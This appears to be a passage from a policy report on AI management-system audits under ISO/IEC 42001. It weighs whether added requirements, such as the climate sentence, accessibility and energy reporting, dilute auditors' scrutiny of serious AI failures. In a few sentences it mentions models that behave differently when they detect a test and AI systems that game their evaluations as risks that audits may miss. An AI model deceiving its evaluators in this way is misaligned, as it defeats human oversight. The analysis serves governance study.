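One example is a producer with 125 people and a single AI system for cars. It works under two regulatory frameworks and has added two controls. Under Option A, its audit takes 12 + 1 + 0.2 = 13.2 days. The example for Option B is a broadly similar producer with two AI systems. Its total rises by 10% to 50%, to between 13.2 and 18 days, so the certification body's judgement can change the audit's length by nearly five days.

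The adjustments do not always add audit time where the danger is. In another example, a five-person company has a high-risk medical imaging system. Its audit gains 0.3 days for three extra contracts and half a day for five extra controls, but nothing for the high-risk purpose, because the company has only one sensitive purpose. However, Annex B allows between half a day and two days for each high-risk system, so a certification body could reasonably decide to add time.

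When a company creates a control of its own, its auditors get an extra tenth of a day, or 48 minutes. None of the five adjustments increases audit time for requirements that ISO adds to the standard, such as a new sentence in clause 4.

The general rules for certification bodies are more flexible. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), an Indian accreditation body's checklist, reproduces them in English. In setting the audit time, a certification body must consider "the requirements of the relevant management system standard", along with the complexity of the client and the risks of its products. It could cite those requirements to justify more time after an amendment. Auditors may divide the calculated time among the team but may not reduce the total, which ISO/IEC recommend treating as a minimum. The rules therefore allow a longer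 audit, but competition discourages it, because a firm that quotes nine days may lose the client to one that quotes eight and a half.

The second premise is therefore true of only some additions. It holds for a sentence that ISO adds to the common text, but fails, at least in part, when a requirement reaches the company through a second regulatory framework or as an additional control. If a company adds a control on accessibility, for example, the auditors get 48 more minutes. That may be too little for a proper test with a screen reader, but they do not have to take all their time for it from something else. Twenty such controls reach the two-day limit, and any more have to fit into the same hours.

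Auditors also get separate time, if they need it, to evaluate how a client corrects each nonconformity. If an auditor found that a company had ignored the climate question, following up would not have to reduce the time for AI risks.

### No extra days for the climate clause

When ISO amended its older standards in February 2024, certification bodies had to tell clients what would happen at their next audit. BSI's *IAF/ISO Joint Communiqué on the addition of Climate Change* gives a one-word answer, "No", to the question of whether audit time and costs would increase. DEKRA, a German-owned certification company, gave the same answer in its *Important Update on Climate Change Considerations in Management Systems Standards* (2024), saying it had added no time to its standard calculation.

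Neither company was writing about AI. BSI's list of affected standards omits ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, which contained the sentence when it was first published, so there is no earlier version without it for comparison. But the standard's audit times match those in an older table for security, so the result looks much the same.

The accreditation forum IAF treated the amendments as a clarification but still expected auditors to act on them. If a company decides that climate change is relevant, the auditor has to check that the company has included it, as required, in any objectives and mitigation work. If the company decides it is not relevant, the auditor has to check that the company's process for deciding this is effective. A company that cannot show it has considered the matter should receive "a suitable finding".

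The British accreditation body, UKAS, passed this on within days in *Inclusion of Climate Change considerations within Management System Standards* (2024), and its Irish counterpart, INAB, did so in May in *Inclusion of Climate Change Considerations within Management System Standards* (2024). Both said they would check that certification bodies were covering the topic. INAB planned to do this when it reviewed files and watched audits, with "no extra visits", so the accreditation bodies were also fitting the new text into their existing time.

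This argument has some merit. If companies already had to consider every relevant issue, including climate change, auditors should already have had time to check that they did. Charging every client for another tenth of a day would have been hard to justify when many could answer in two minutes. But certification bodies also had a commercial reason to give this answer, since most clients dislike price increases.

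An auditor who had never asked about climate change now had to do so within the same number of days, even though the sentence was called a clarification. IAF itself used the phrase "the new requirement" at the end of its decision.

The time this takes depends partly on how often the answer leads to a dispute. Croft, who chaired the group that proposed the text, thought it "highly unlikely" that an auditor would raise a nonconformity at the first audit after the amendments, let alone a major one that could threaten the certificate. If so, the check usually involved only a question, an answer and perhaps a line in the audit report. This was a prediction, and there is no public count of climate findings to compare it with. It also concerned companies already certified under another standard. A company seeking its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meets the climate sentence in its initial audit,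 with no earlier version of the standard to get used to.

Later guidance can also add to the work that a short sentence in a standard creates. Although the climate sentence does not specifically require documents, DEKRA advised companies to document the adjustments they make in response to climate change. It attached a table of seven areas where climate change might affect them and another of eight steps for dealing with it. This advice may be useful to a company with a factory on a river, but a software company that follows all of it could produce a long climate assessment, and the auditor would have to read at least some of it.

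### The arithmetic of one more requirement

Suppose an audit takes *D* days of *h* hours, and the auditors have *n* items to check. The mean time per item, in minutes, is

60*hD* / *n*

For a producer with 26 to 45 people, *D* is 8.5 and *h* is 8, which gives 4,080 minutes. The number of items depends on how one counts them, but assuming a round *n* = 100, the mean is 40.8 minutes per item. Adding five items without adding days reduces the mean to 38.9 minutes, a drop of just under 5%.

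The mean of 40.8 minutes per item includes planning and reporting. If only 70% of that time goes on the audit itself, the mean falls to 28.6 minutes. The time per item also depends on company size, ranging from 24 minutes for a producer with ten people to 134 minutes for one with 10,700.

However, no auditor gives each item the same time. Checking that a company has an AI policy may take ten minutes, while reviewing its risk assessment could take half a day. To allow for this, give each item *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and let *W* be the sum of all the weights. If *T* is the total time, the item gets

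*t<sub>i</sub>* = *T* × *w<sub>i</sub>* / *W*

Suppose the original 100 items have an average weight of 1, so *W* is 100. If reviewing the risk assessment has a weight of 5, it gets 204 minutes. Adding an item with weight *a* raises the sum of the weights to 100 + *a* and reduces the time for each original item to 100/(100 + *a*) of what it was. The table shows this for three additions, with invented weights.

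| Addition | Total added weight | Time the addition takes | Time left for the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence like the climate sentence | 0.05 | 2 minutes | 203.9 minutes |
| Twenty such sentences | 1 | 40 minutes | 202.0 minutes |
| One duty that requires testing | 4 | 157 minutes | 196.2 minutes |

Adding a single light sentence shortens the review of the risk assessment by about six seconds. On these assumptions, ISO would have to add about 222 such sentences to cut the time spent on the older items by a tenth. This seriously weakens any version of the dilution claim that relies on the climate sentence alone.

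Small additions can still add up, because each one leaves auditors slightly less time for everything else and the rules don't provide more. But the table also shows that the number of additions matters less than how much work each one requires. A single duty to test an interface would take almost four times as long as twenty sentences like the one on climate. An effort to protect auditors' hours would therefore do best to start with the few additions that require substantial work.

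The time an auditor spends on a sentence also varies. The two-minute estimate applies if the company answers "no" and has a sensible reason. If it answers "yes", the auditor has to follow the issue into the company's planning, which could take an hour. That hour may not be wasted, since the failure of a data centre during a heatwave could also disable an AI system that a hospital relies on.

#### Why the mean can mislead

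Adding five items lowers the simple mean from 40.8 to 38.9 minutes per item, whether the new items are trivial or demanding. This drop suggests that the original 100 items have lost 194 minutes in total. If the five additions are all like the climate sentence, the true loss is about 10 minutes out of 68 hours.

Both formulas also treat the items as separate, but auditors often deal with several at once. A single conversation with a manager might cover the organisation's context, its interested parties and its role in the AI supply chain. Adding climate change to that conversation takes less time than holding a separate one.

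There is also a mistake in the other direction, because the weighted formula spreads the loss evenly. No item loses more than about 4% of its time, even in the last row of the table, and items with no weight have no time to lose. An auditor who is running late may not trim every item equally. It is easier to cut short an open-ended task, such as reading test logs for anything odd, than to skip a question that needs an answer in the report. If the whole 157 minutes came out of the review of the risk assessment, only 47 minutes would be left. If they came out of checking document control instead, nobody might be worse off. The formula gives the total time lost but doesn't show which items would actually lose it.

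The number of minutes also doesn't measure how much an auditor would have found in them. An auditor might spend the last eight minutes with a risk register re-reading it, or might only then notice that the test results are from an older version of the model.

Time is tightest in surveillance audits. For a producer with ten people, a year's surveillance takes about 1.7 days, or about 800 minutes. Two minutes on climate change is 0.25% of that, instead of 0.08%. This is still tiny, although the auditor may ask again every year. Surveillance does not have to cover the whole system each time. The auditor must cover internal audits, management review, complaints and changes, among other things, and has some freedom over the rest.

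### Expertise and what auditors look for

ISO/IEC set minimum qualifications for auditors of AI management systems, and NABCB reproduces them. Auditors need at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. (The wording could also mean one year in addition to the four.) They also need at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits, and experience of at least ten audit days or three audits of other management systems.

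An audit team leader should normally have experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had this by 2025, three information security audits are an acceptable substitute until the end of 2027. Many of the people now leading AI audits may therefore know security audits best. Security experience is useful for protecting model weights but less useful for judging whether a test of a model's behaviour is any good.

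Accredia added to these rules after pilot projects and its first accreditations. It wants auditors' experience of AI to be continuous and relevant to current technology. Otherwise, someone whose year of AI work was in 2015 might qualify. It also expects certification bodies to show, through tests or simulated audits, that training courses worked.

The members of an audit team must collectively know about risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where applicable, security, though no one member has to know all of these. They must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. The list does not include testing for dangerous capabilities or for models that behave differently when they detect a test. The team may include an expert in these subjects but does not have to.

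The climate sentence requires almost no expertise from auditors. BSI said that it would not send sustainability experts to every audit, and DEKRA said that its auditors did not need to be experts on climate change. This keeps the cost down, but auditors without the relevant knowledge will find it hard to judge how well a company considered climate change, though they can establish that it did.

A duty to make an AI system accessible would be different, because checking it requires someone who knows how to use a screen reader. The rules are unclear about whether that person's time would reduce the auditors' time. Under the general standard for certification bodies, a technical expert's hours do not count towards the audit time. In the AI supplement, however, ISO/IEC say that the days in Annex A relate to the work of the audit team and any technical experts on site. If a certification body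 takes this to mean that experts' hours count, each day with an accessibility tester would leave one day less for the auditors. The same would apply to a machine learning engineer, so this reading would discourage certification bodies from bringing in the people who might find an alignment-relevant failure.

Accreditation bodies influence what auditors think to look for, although this is harder to put into rules. Accredia tells certification bodies that they will assess the technical and business reasons for adopting AI, but above all how the organisation protects people's rights and freedoms. An auditor who has read this will probably look hard for discrimination. Accredia also requires certification bodies to submit the checklists and instructions they give to audit teams, so it can see which topics auditors are told to ask about.

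Auditors have more reason to cover a named topic than an unnamed one. UKAS and INAB said that they would check whether auditors had covered climate change, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to put a line about it in every report. An auditor who spends ten minutes following up a strange test result may have nothing to show for it. The climate line could therefore take slightly more attention from other work than the two minutes needed to write it, though two minutes of extra paperwork is still not very much.

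The client can also limit what auditors see. Before the audit, it can tell the certification body that certain information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit adequately without that information, and refuse to proceed if it can't. An audit team with plenty of time may therefore still not see the evidence it needs.

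### Evidence from other kinds of inspection

There appears to be no published study of how auditors divide their time in ISO/IEC 42001 audits, or of what they miss when time is short. Certification bodies must record and justify the length of each audit, but the rules do not require them to record the time spent on each clause, and most client information is confidential. The best available evidence comes from other inspectors and auditors.

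Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, examined 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. They compared the number of violations reported at different points in the inspectors' working day, allowing for differences between inspectors and between the places they visited. Inspectors reported about 3.7% fewer violations for each additional hour they had already spent on inspections that day, and about 5% fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

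The kitchens were presumably no cleaner in the afternoon, so most likely tired or hurried inspectors found or reported less. This supports the general idea that attention is limited. But the inspectors worked longer days without having more requirements to check, and an AI audit is a planned project lasting several days, so it would be a mistake to apply the 3.7% figure to an extra clause.

Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors reported more violations after visiting a kitchen with poor results. The earlier visit seems to have affected how hard they looked at the next kitchen. An inspector's expectations can thus change the findings even if the inspection takes the same amount of time.

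López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, studied what happens when many of a financial audit office's clients end their financial year at the same time, so that much of the office's work falls in the same few weeks. Clients of the more congested offices had larger unexplained accounting adjustments and were more likely to only just meet their earnings targets. Both are common signs that managers have adjusted the accounts and the auditors have let it pass, but they are indirect, since nobody knows what a perfect audit would have found.

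Auditors believe that overwork harms their audits. Persellin, Schmidt, Vandervelde and Wilkins (2019) surveyed 776 current and former auditors for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*. On average, respondents worked five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer. At the height of the busy season, they often exceeded it by 20 hours. People who feel overworked may exaggerate the consequences, so the survey is weaker evidence than the food inspections.

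Goodwin and Wu (2016) reached a different result in *What is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?* They argued that partners in accounting firms generally take on as many clients as they can handle, and they found no general link in Australian data between a partner's number of clients and audit quality. If certification bodies also adjust, for example by giving a difficult client to a faster auditor, a few more requirements may do no harm. But ISO/IEC 42001 auditors cannot reduce their workload by skipping a clause, as accounting partners can by declining a client.

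These studies concern workload, but research on expertise suggests that who does the work could matter at least as much. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, or when the factory under audit paid their fees. Companies normally pay the certification bodies that audit them. On this evidence, a better-trained team, or a different way of paying for it, might improve scrutiny of AI risks more than deleting a sentence about climate change.

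#### Checklists

Direct evidence on checklist length is scarce, but some experiments show how a list can direct attention. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Pincus asked 137 auditors to judge the risk of fraud from case materials, some with a questionnaire listing warning signs and others without one. Those with the questionnaire considered a more complete and uniform set of signs. But when the case involved fraud, the auditors without the questionnaire judged the risk better.

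One possible reason is that many reassuring answers can outweigh a few alarming ones. An AI auditor who has ticked ninety satisfactory items might give too little weight to one odd result. Pincus compared auditors with and without a list but did not vary its length, so the experiment does not show that adding items does harm. It does suggest that auditors can cover every topic and still miss the important one.

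Experts can also miss what they are not looking for, even with enough time and skill. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it.

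An auditor searching for missing signatures could miss evidence of a dangerous model in much the same way. This can be an argument for naming topics in a standard, because a radiologist with "gorilla" on the checklist would have found it. Supporters of the climate sentence can reasonably say that it is there to keep auditors from overlooking the topic. The same reasoning would favour naming the failures that could do the most damage, and a sentence on whether a company's AI system could game its evaluation would add little length.

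## Whether the added requirements are proportionate

A requirement that takes up auditors' time may still deserve it. One way to decide is to ask whether the requirement is proportionate, which comes down to three questions, close to the ones European courts ask about legislation:

1. Does the requirement serve its aim?
2. Would something less burdensome do as well?
3. Is the benefit worth the cost?

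If a requirement does nothing to achieve its aim, it hardly matters how little burden it imposes. Whether a requirement is proportionate also depends on what one takes its aim to be, and its supporters often have more than one in mind.

### Accessibility

The EU AI Act's accessibility duty does well on all three questions, at least for interfaces. It is meant to let disabled people use high-risk AI systems. If a tester finds that a job application form does not work with a screen reader, the developer can repair it so that blind applicants can apply. The duty probably does less for an applicant whom the model marks down for poor eye contact, because the older directives behind the duty mainly cover interfaces.

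Voluntary guidance would cost less but probably wouldn't work as well, because employers rarely hear from the applicants they have shut out. A special accessibility standard for AI would be more burdensome than necessary, because Europe already has an accessibility standard for websites and software. A binding duty that relies on the existing standard is about the lightest measure that would work.

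Whether the benefit is worth the cost depends partly on how many people use the system. Suppose that testing and repairing the form costs €20,000, and that one applicant in 200 uses a screen reader. If 100,000 people apply through the tool, the work costs €40 for each screen-reader user who can now apply. If only 1,000 people apply, it costs €4,000 for each of those users. Some people would call even €4,000 a fair price for a chance at a job, and legislators did not make the duty depend on this calculation. But the example suggests that the duty is easiest to justify for a product that a developer sells to many employers.

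### Energy reporting

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume. This clearly helps if the aim is to give regulators a figure, but the link to reducing consumption is much weaker, because documenting energy use does not itself save electricity and developers already have a strong financial reason to avoid waste. The largest AI developers now build data centre campuses on the scale of one gigawatt. A campus drawing that much power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which costs about $526 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

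Legislators have already made the reporting duty fairly light, since developers may use an estimate and companies that only use a model do not have to report anything.

Extending the duty to every user of AI would be hard to defend. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a firm whose staff send a million prompts a year uses 240 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household fridge uses in a year, though long tasks by AI agents use far more. The firm could not measure this itself and would have to ask its supplier, which has already recorded the total.

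Documenting energy use costs large developers little because they already pay for metered electricity. The benefit is also modest for now. Developers must show the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, and the Commission was still consulting on a common method of measurement in 2026. Without a common method, differences between two developers' figures may reflect their accounting more than their models. The duty therefore looks proportionate for the few companies that train large models, and would be more so with an agreed method.

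### The climate sentence

ISO's stated aims for the climate sentence differ greatly in ambition. In the London Declaration, ISO promised that its standards would speed up progress towards the Paris Agreement. The sentence can do little for that aim, because a company can comply by deciding that climate change isn't relevant to it, or by deciding that it is and building a flood wall. The joint IAF/ISO communiqué sets a much easier aim, which is to make sure that climate change is "not overlooked". The sentence meets this aim almost by definition, since every certified company has to answer the question of whether climate change is relevant.

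The question is more useful for some companies than for others. Croft gives the examples of a ski resort without snow, a food company whose crops suffer in a drought, and a train operator whose services break down in extreme heat. For AI, the closest equivalent is a company that relies on large data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and would use about 945 by 2030, with AI as the main reason for the growth. A one-gigawatt campus would account for about 2% of the 2024 figure.

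Clause 4.1 is about whether the AI management system can achieve its results, so heavy use of electricity does not by itself make climate change relevant. But a developer with a gigawatt campus would struggle to justify answering that climate change is not relevant, because it needs more cooling in a heatwave, just when the grid is under strain, and its customers may want to know the emissions behind the service. The firm with a million prompts could reasonably give that answer in one line, and Croft says that such an answer "is OK".

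The certification body Schellman, which audits AWS, gives a different reason for considering climate change relevant to ISO/IEC 42001. In an article republished by the Cloud Security Alliance as *Is Climate Change an Issue for Your ISO Certification?* (2024), it argues that AI could help companies calculate their emissions and plan how to cut them, and that this requires trustworthy AI. That is true, but it concerns what AI can do for the climate. If it counted as a reason to answer "yes", a company could answer "yes" whether or not climate change threatened its own systems.

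Suppose that each certified company spends an hour a year on the question, worth €100, and that a company that discovers a real threat in time saves €20,000. The sentence pays for itself if it leads one company in 200 to such a discovery. About a third of respondents to BSI's survey had not considered climate change before, which would be about 67 of the 200. It seems likely enough that one of them would benefit, though nobody appears to have counted such cases.

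The cost rises if companies spend more than an hour on the sentence. Schellman tells companies that they "must" determine whether climate is relevant, document the conclusion and audit it, although the sentence does not specifically require documents. Where climate is relevant and material, Schellman also suggests considering an international standard for reporting climate risks to investors. If companies spend two working days on all this, it costs them €1,600 each, and the sentence has to help one company in every 12 or 13 to justify the cost. The sentence is therefore proportionate only if companies and auditors keep their response small.

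### What stops auditors from overdoing it

ISO and IAF foresaw this problem. They wrote that it "is not the intention of the changes" to turn, for example, a road traffic safety audit into one that gives climate change disproportionate weight. In the same sentence, they added that this "does not of course understate the importance of Climate Change". An auditor could find some support in that wording for spending either two minutes or two hours on the topic.

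The communiqué includes no way to enforce this intention. It sets no limit on the time auditors spend on climate change and promises only further guidance from IAF. That guidance and the accreditation bodies' checks were meant to ensure that auditors covered the topic, not to limit how long they spent on it. An auditor can therefore get into trouble for skipping climate change but breaks no obvious rule by spending an hour too long on it. IAF, one of the two organisations behind the communiqué, no longer exists.

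Some indirect limits apply to how far an auditor can pursue climate change. An auditor must base a nonconformity on a requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't limit how much a company may emit, so the auditor cannot fail a company for high emissions. The company can appeal to the certification body against a finding it considers unfair. Certification bodies also want to keep their clients, who are unlikely to want to pay for a long discussion of climate change. But these limits affect findings and fees more than how the auditor uses the time available. Because total audit time is fixed, an overlong climate discussion doesn't increase the client's bill but leaves less time for the rest of the audit.

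Accreditation bodies could enforce the intention without a new rule. They already observe some audits, and could note when a topic takes up far more time than its importance to the client justifies. This would require judgement, as much of their assessment already does.

### Lighter ways to cover climate change

Even a sentence that adds little work is disproportionate if something less burdensome would achieve as much. The most drastic way to avoid the added sentence is for a standard not to use the common text. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, is the only notable exception Croft mentions. It is meant for "regulatory purposes", and its 2016 edition kept an older structure that regulators already knew. American rules for device makers have incorporated that edition since February 2026, so the industry benefits considerably from a stable text.

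ISO amended 31 standards to require companies to decide whether climate change is relevant to their management systems. These include the standard for packaging medicines but not ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices. A company that makes blister packs for pills therefore has to make this decision, while a company that makes pacemakers does not, unless it also uses one of the amended standards. It seems unlikely that this difference is based on a comparison of the two companies' exposure to climate change.

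Leaving the common text would do ISO/IEC 42001 more harm than good. ISO 13485 lacks the climate sentence, but it also lacks the general duty to consider external issues. An AI committee that left would have to write that duty again, and companies would find it harder to combine the standard with their security management system. In return, most companies would save a few minutes. JTC 21 had a better reason to write its own structure for EN 18286, because that standard was meant to match a particular law.

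A separate document is better suited to a subject that needs detail. NIST, for example, adds "profiles" to its AI Risk Management Framework for particular settings, so a hospital and a power company can each use the documents they need. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile on generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure. Europe similarly covers environmental impact in a separate technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. But people who have never thought about a subject are unlikely to look for a document about it. Croft calls it a common misconception that climate change matters only to organisations that have chosen an environmental or energy standard.

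A committee could instead include a topic only where it affects the standard's own subject. For example, an AI standard might require a company to plan for heat, floods and power shortages if they could stop an AI system from working safely. The company would still have to find out whether they could, so this wording would save little time. But the answer would be about AI, and an auditor who followed it up would be examining how the system might fail. However, each committee would have to write its own version, so standards would share less text.

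The lightest option is a note, which would remind companies to consider climate change but would not let auditors raise a nonconformity against those that ignored it. The AI committee had already written a note listing five kinds of external issue, from legal requirements to competition, and could have added climate change as a sixth. It is unknown whether a note would work as well as a requirement. BSI surveyed organisations whose standards had received both the binding sentence and the note on interested parties, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two. ISO could have tried the note first and added a requirement only if companies ignored it.

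### Deletion and the NIST framework

The simplest alternative is to delete a topic. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

The instruction does not fit the framework very well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's separate profile on generative AI does discuss it, but the plan names only the framework. The framework also does not contain the phrase "climate change". NIST would most likely have to change the passages about diversity and the environment, which the table describes, based on NIST's *AI RMF Core* and the appendix on how AI differs from other software.

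| Passage | Content | What a careless deletion could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3 | A heading on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce | Govern 3.2, on who is responsible for overseeing AI systems |
| Govern 3.1 | A diverse team informs decisions about risk | Diversity of disciplines and expertise, as well as of demographics |
| Map 1.2 | People with varied skills and backgrounds establish how a system will be used | The advice to involve several disciplines |
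| Measure 2.12 | The organisation assesses the environmental impact of training and managing models | A prompt to record the energy used in training |
| Appendix B | Computing costs and their effect on the environment, in a list of AI risks | Nothing else |

Three of the 72 numbered subcategories (4%) in NIST's framework are plainly about diversity or the environment: Govern 3.1, Map 1.2 and Measure 2.12. Removing them would not free any official audit time, because nobody certifies companies against the framework. Removing the whole Govern 3 category would also remove a safety measure, because NIST put human oversight of AI under that category's diversity heading.

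The revision has been slow. In February 2026, lobbyists expected a new version soon, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). In August, more than a year after the instruction, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and it does not appear to have published a new version since. NIST promised a table recording every revision, so readers will be able to see what changed when the new version comes out.

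#### Whether safety gained anything

There is no sign so far that safety content has replaced the condemned passages. The framework already contained a strong statement on catastrophic risk. NIST wrote in 2023 that where such risks are present, organisations should safely stop building and deploying the system until they have the risks under adequate control. This is less strict than it sounds, because the same document lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. Still, also covering diversity and the environment did not prevent NIST from including the statement.

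Safety work has grown elsewhere. CSET's summary of the Action Plan lists separate items on testing advanced models for national security risks, research into interpreting and controlling AI, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on responding to AI incidents, including harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. It published the findings in November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). (Federal agencies now use "SI", short for "super intelligence", as a name for AI in general.) Later in November, NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

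None of this work had to wait for the deletions. The White House asked for more safety work and less text on diversity in the same plan, and NIST has delivered the safety work but has not finished removing the text. If anything, revising the framework has taken up some of NIST's time. The deletions would affect only 4% of the subcategories, so even if a shorter framework eventually helps companies concentrate on serious risks, the effect would be hard to detect.

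#### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the deletion have mostly made a different argument. Fortune (2025) describes the aim as countering the liberal bias that some of President Trump's technology industry backers see in chatbots. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's demand that AI bought by the government reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". On this view, the references are objectionable even if they take up no time.

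The plan comes closer to arguing about proportionality when it discusses subsidies for chip factories. The previous administration had tied these to commitments such as providing childcare for workers, and the plan calls for removing "all extraneous policy requirements". It is reasonable that a programme to build chip factories should focus on building them. But someone still has to decide which requirements are extraneous, and childcare may well help a factory find staff.

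Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Truthout that a related executive order on government purchases of AI could "undercut efforts to eliminate bias". Venzke was not discussing NIST's revision, but a similar concern applies to it if NIST interprets "diversity, equity and inclusion" broadly enough to cover tests for discrimination.

Businesses have a more practical objection. Ten industry groups, representing banks, carmakers and technology firms among others, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to support keeping the framework. Lobbyists told Axios they feared a broad rewrite would disrupt compliance work that companies had already spent time and money on, and might prompt states to issue their own rules. Removing a requirement also creates work, because a company that has built its procedures around a text has to check what changed, even if the new version is shorter. For a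 sentence that takes five minutes to answer, this could easily be more work than leaving it in.

### Why people overlook removal

The White House did consider removing something. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz, 2021) found that people often fail to consider this option. In one experiment, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure so that its roof could hold a brick above a toy figure. They earned a dollar for succeeding and lost ten cents for each piece they added. The roof rested on a single block at one corner, and the cheapest solution was to remove that block so that the roof sat flat on the layer below.

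Only 41% of participants removed a piece. When the researchers mentioned that removing pieces was free, the figure rose to 61%. Removal was free for both groups, so it seems that many people who weren't reminded had not thought of it.

In other experiments, participants had to make a pattern symmetrical by adding or removing coloured squares. They were more likely to miss the shorter solution, removing squares, when a second task distracted them, and less likely to miss it after practice. The researchers also looked at suggestions that staff and students sent to a new university president, and found that about 11% involved getting rid of something.

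The suggestions to the university president are probably the closest match to a standards committee, but they are also the weakest evidence. People may have thought of removing a programme and decided not to offend its supporters, or may have liked the programmes they had. The Lego experiment rules out these explanations because it has an obvious best answer, nobody to offend and no history. None of these conditions holds for a standards committee, whose members also have weeks to consider a draft and may keep a clause because an organisation fought for it and would fight again.

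The experiments therefore make it plausible that committees overlook deletions, but they cannot show how much of the build-up in standards comes from this and how much from politics. Nor do they show that committees should remove more. A participant can see that the roof holds without the Lego block, but a committee may not learn for years what a deleted clause was preventing.

Still, ISO could try a simple experiment based on the reminder. When it sends a standard out for review, it could ask national bodies to name one requirement they would remove and explain why. This should produce useful suggestions if unnecessary requirements are there because people overlooked them. If they are there for political reasons, they will probably stay, but their defenders will have had to explain what they are for.

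### The case for cross-cutting requirements

Standards bodies divide their work by subject, but some harms involve more than one. ISO's energy committee knows how to run an efficient building, and its AI committee knows how to manage an AI system, but neither is the obvious place to ask whether a company needs its largest model for a task that a small one could do. Similarly, an expert on accessible websites may never look at how a model scores an interview, and an expert on bias may never try an application form with a screen reader. If each committee kept strictly to its own subject, every standard might look well designed and still fail to protect a blind job applicant.

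Leaving such topics to voluntary standards is flawed because the organisations most likely to adopt an environmental standard are those that already care about the environment. A sentence in the common text also reaches organisations that do not. The one-third of BSI's respondents who had not considered climate change already ran certified management systems, and a general duty to consider all relevant issues had not prompted them to consider it.

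People who worry mainly about catastrophic AI failures have a reason to want this mechanism kept. Hospitals, water companies and food producers increasingly rely on AI, but their managers may use a quality or safety standard and never read one about AI. The most effective way to reach them might be to add a sentence to the common text requiring every certified organisation to determine whether it relies on an AI system whose failure could cause serious harm. That would be a cross-cutting requirement, and committees on cocoa and adventure tourism could fairly object that it was irrelevant to their work.

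Forced labour, corruption, pandemics and war also belong to no single subject, so someone could use the same grounds to argue for a sentence on each. Some already have their own laws or standards, but so does climate change. ISO would need a way to choose, and the three questions about proportionality would be a reasonable start. ISO could require anyone who proposes a sentence to state a single aim, explain why a note would not be enough, and estimate the time that companies and auditors will spend on it. Setting a date to check the estimate would also help, because a sentence expected to take little time may turn out to take two days.

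## Whether added requirements crowd out scrutiny of catastrophic and alignment failures

A requirement can waste time without making anyone less safe. The last premise of the dilution claim is that the attention a requirement takes would otherwise have gone to catastrophic or alignment-relevant failures. This is crowding out, which happens only if an added requirement reduces scrutiny that existed or would have existed without it.

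Measuring whether a new duty crowds out scrutiny requires comparing the audit with how it would have gone without that duty, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose an auditor spent three hours on a developer's evaluation logs in 2025 but only two in 2026, after a new accessibility duty took effect. The duty may have displaced the third hour, but if the audit team's only machine learning expert left in the meantime, that hour might have disappeared anyway. If the auditor never opened the logs in either year, there was no scrutiny of them to displace, however many duties the standard gained.

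Crowding out includes the loss of scrutiny that would otherwise have existed. For example, a committee might drop a planned clause on deceptive models to make room for one on the environment. This would count even though no auditor had ever checked for deception.

### Which instruments cover loss of control and deception

ISO/IEC 42001 does not name catastrophic or alignment failures. In the introduction, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, ISO and IEC give three reasons why AI may need special management: automated decisions can be hard to explain, developers use machine learning in place of human-written logic, and some systems keep learning and change their behaviour during use. The last of these comes closest to an alignment-relevant failure. Annex C, which is not binding, lists sources of risk such as the level of automation and a lack of transparency, but not deception.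 Nothing in the standard prompts a company to include loss of control in its risk assessment, though an auditor would have to look at it if the company did. According to the introduction, the order of the requirements does not reflect their importance, so an auditor can't tell from the text that the risk assessment matters more than the climate question.

JTC 21's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is somewhat better suited to catching a model that games its tests. One clause covers testing in real-world conditions, which might expose a system that behaves well only in the laboratory, and another covers collecting information after release. CEN-CENELEC also define foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. But no clause title mentions deception or loss of control. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, Article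 43 of the AI Act lets the provider assess its own system without an outside body.

Europe covers the most capable models in a different document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. The chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET explains that developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

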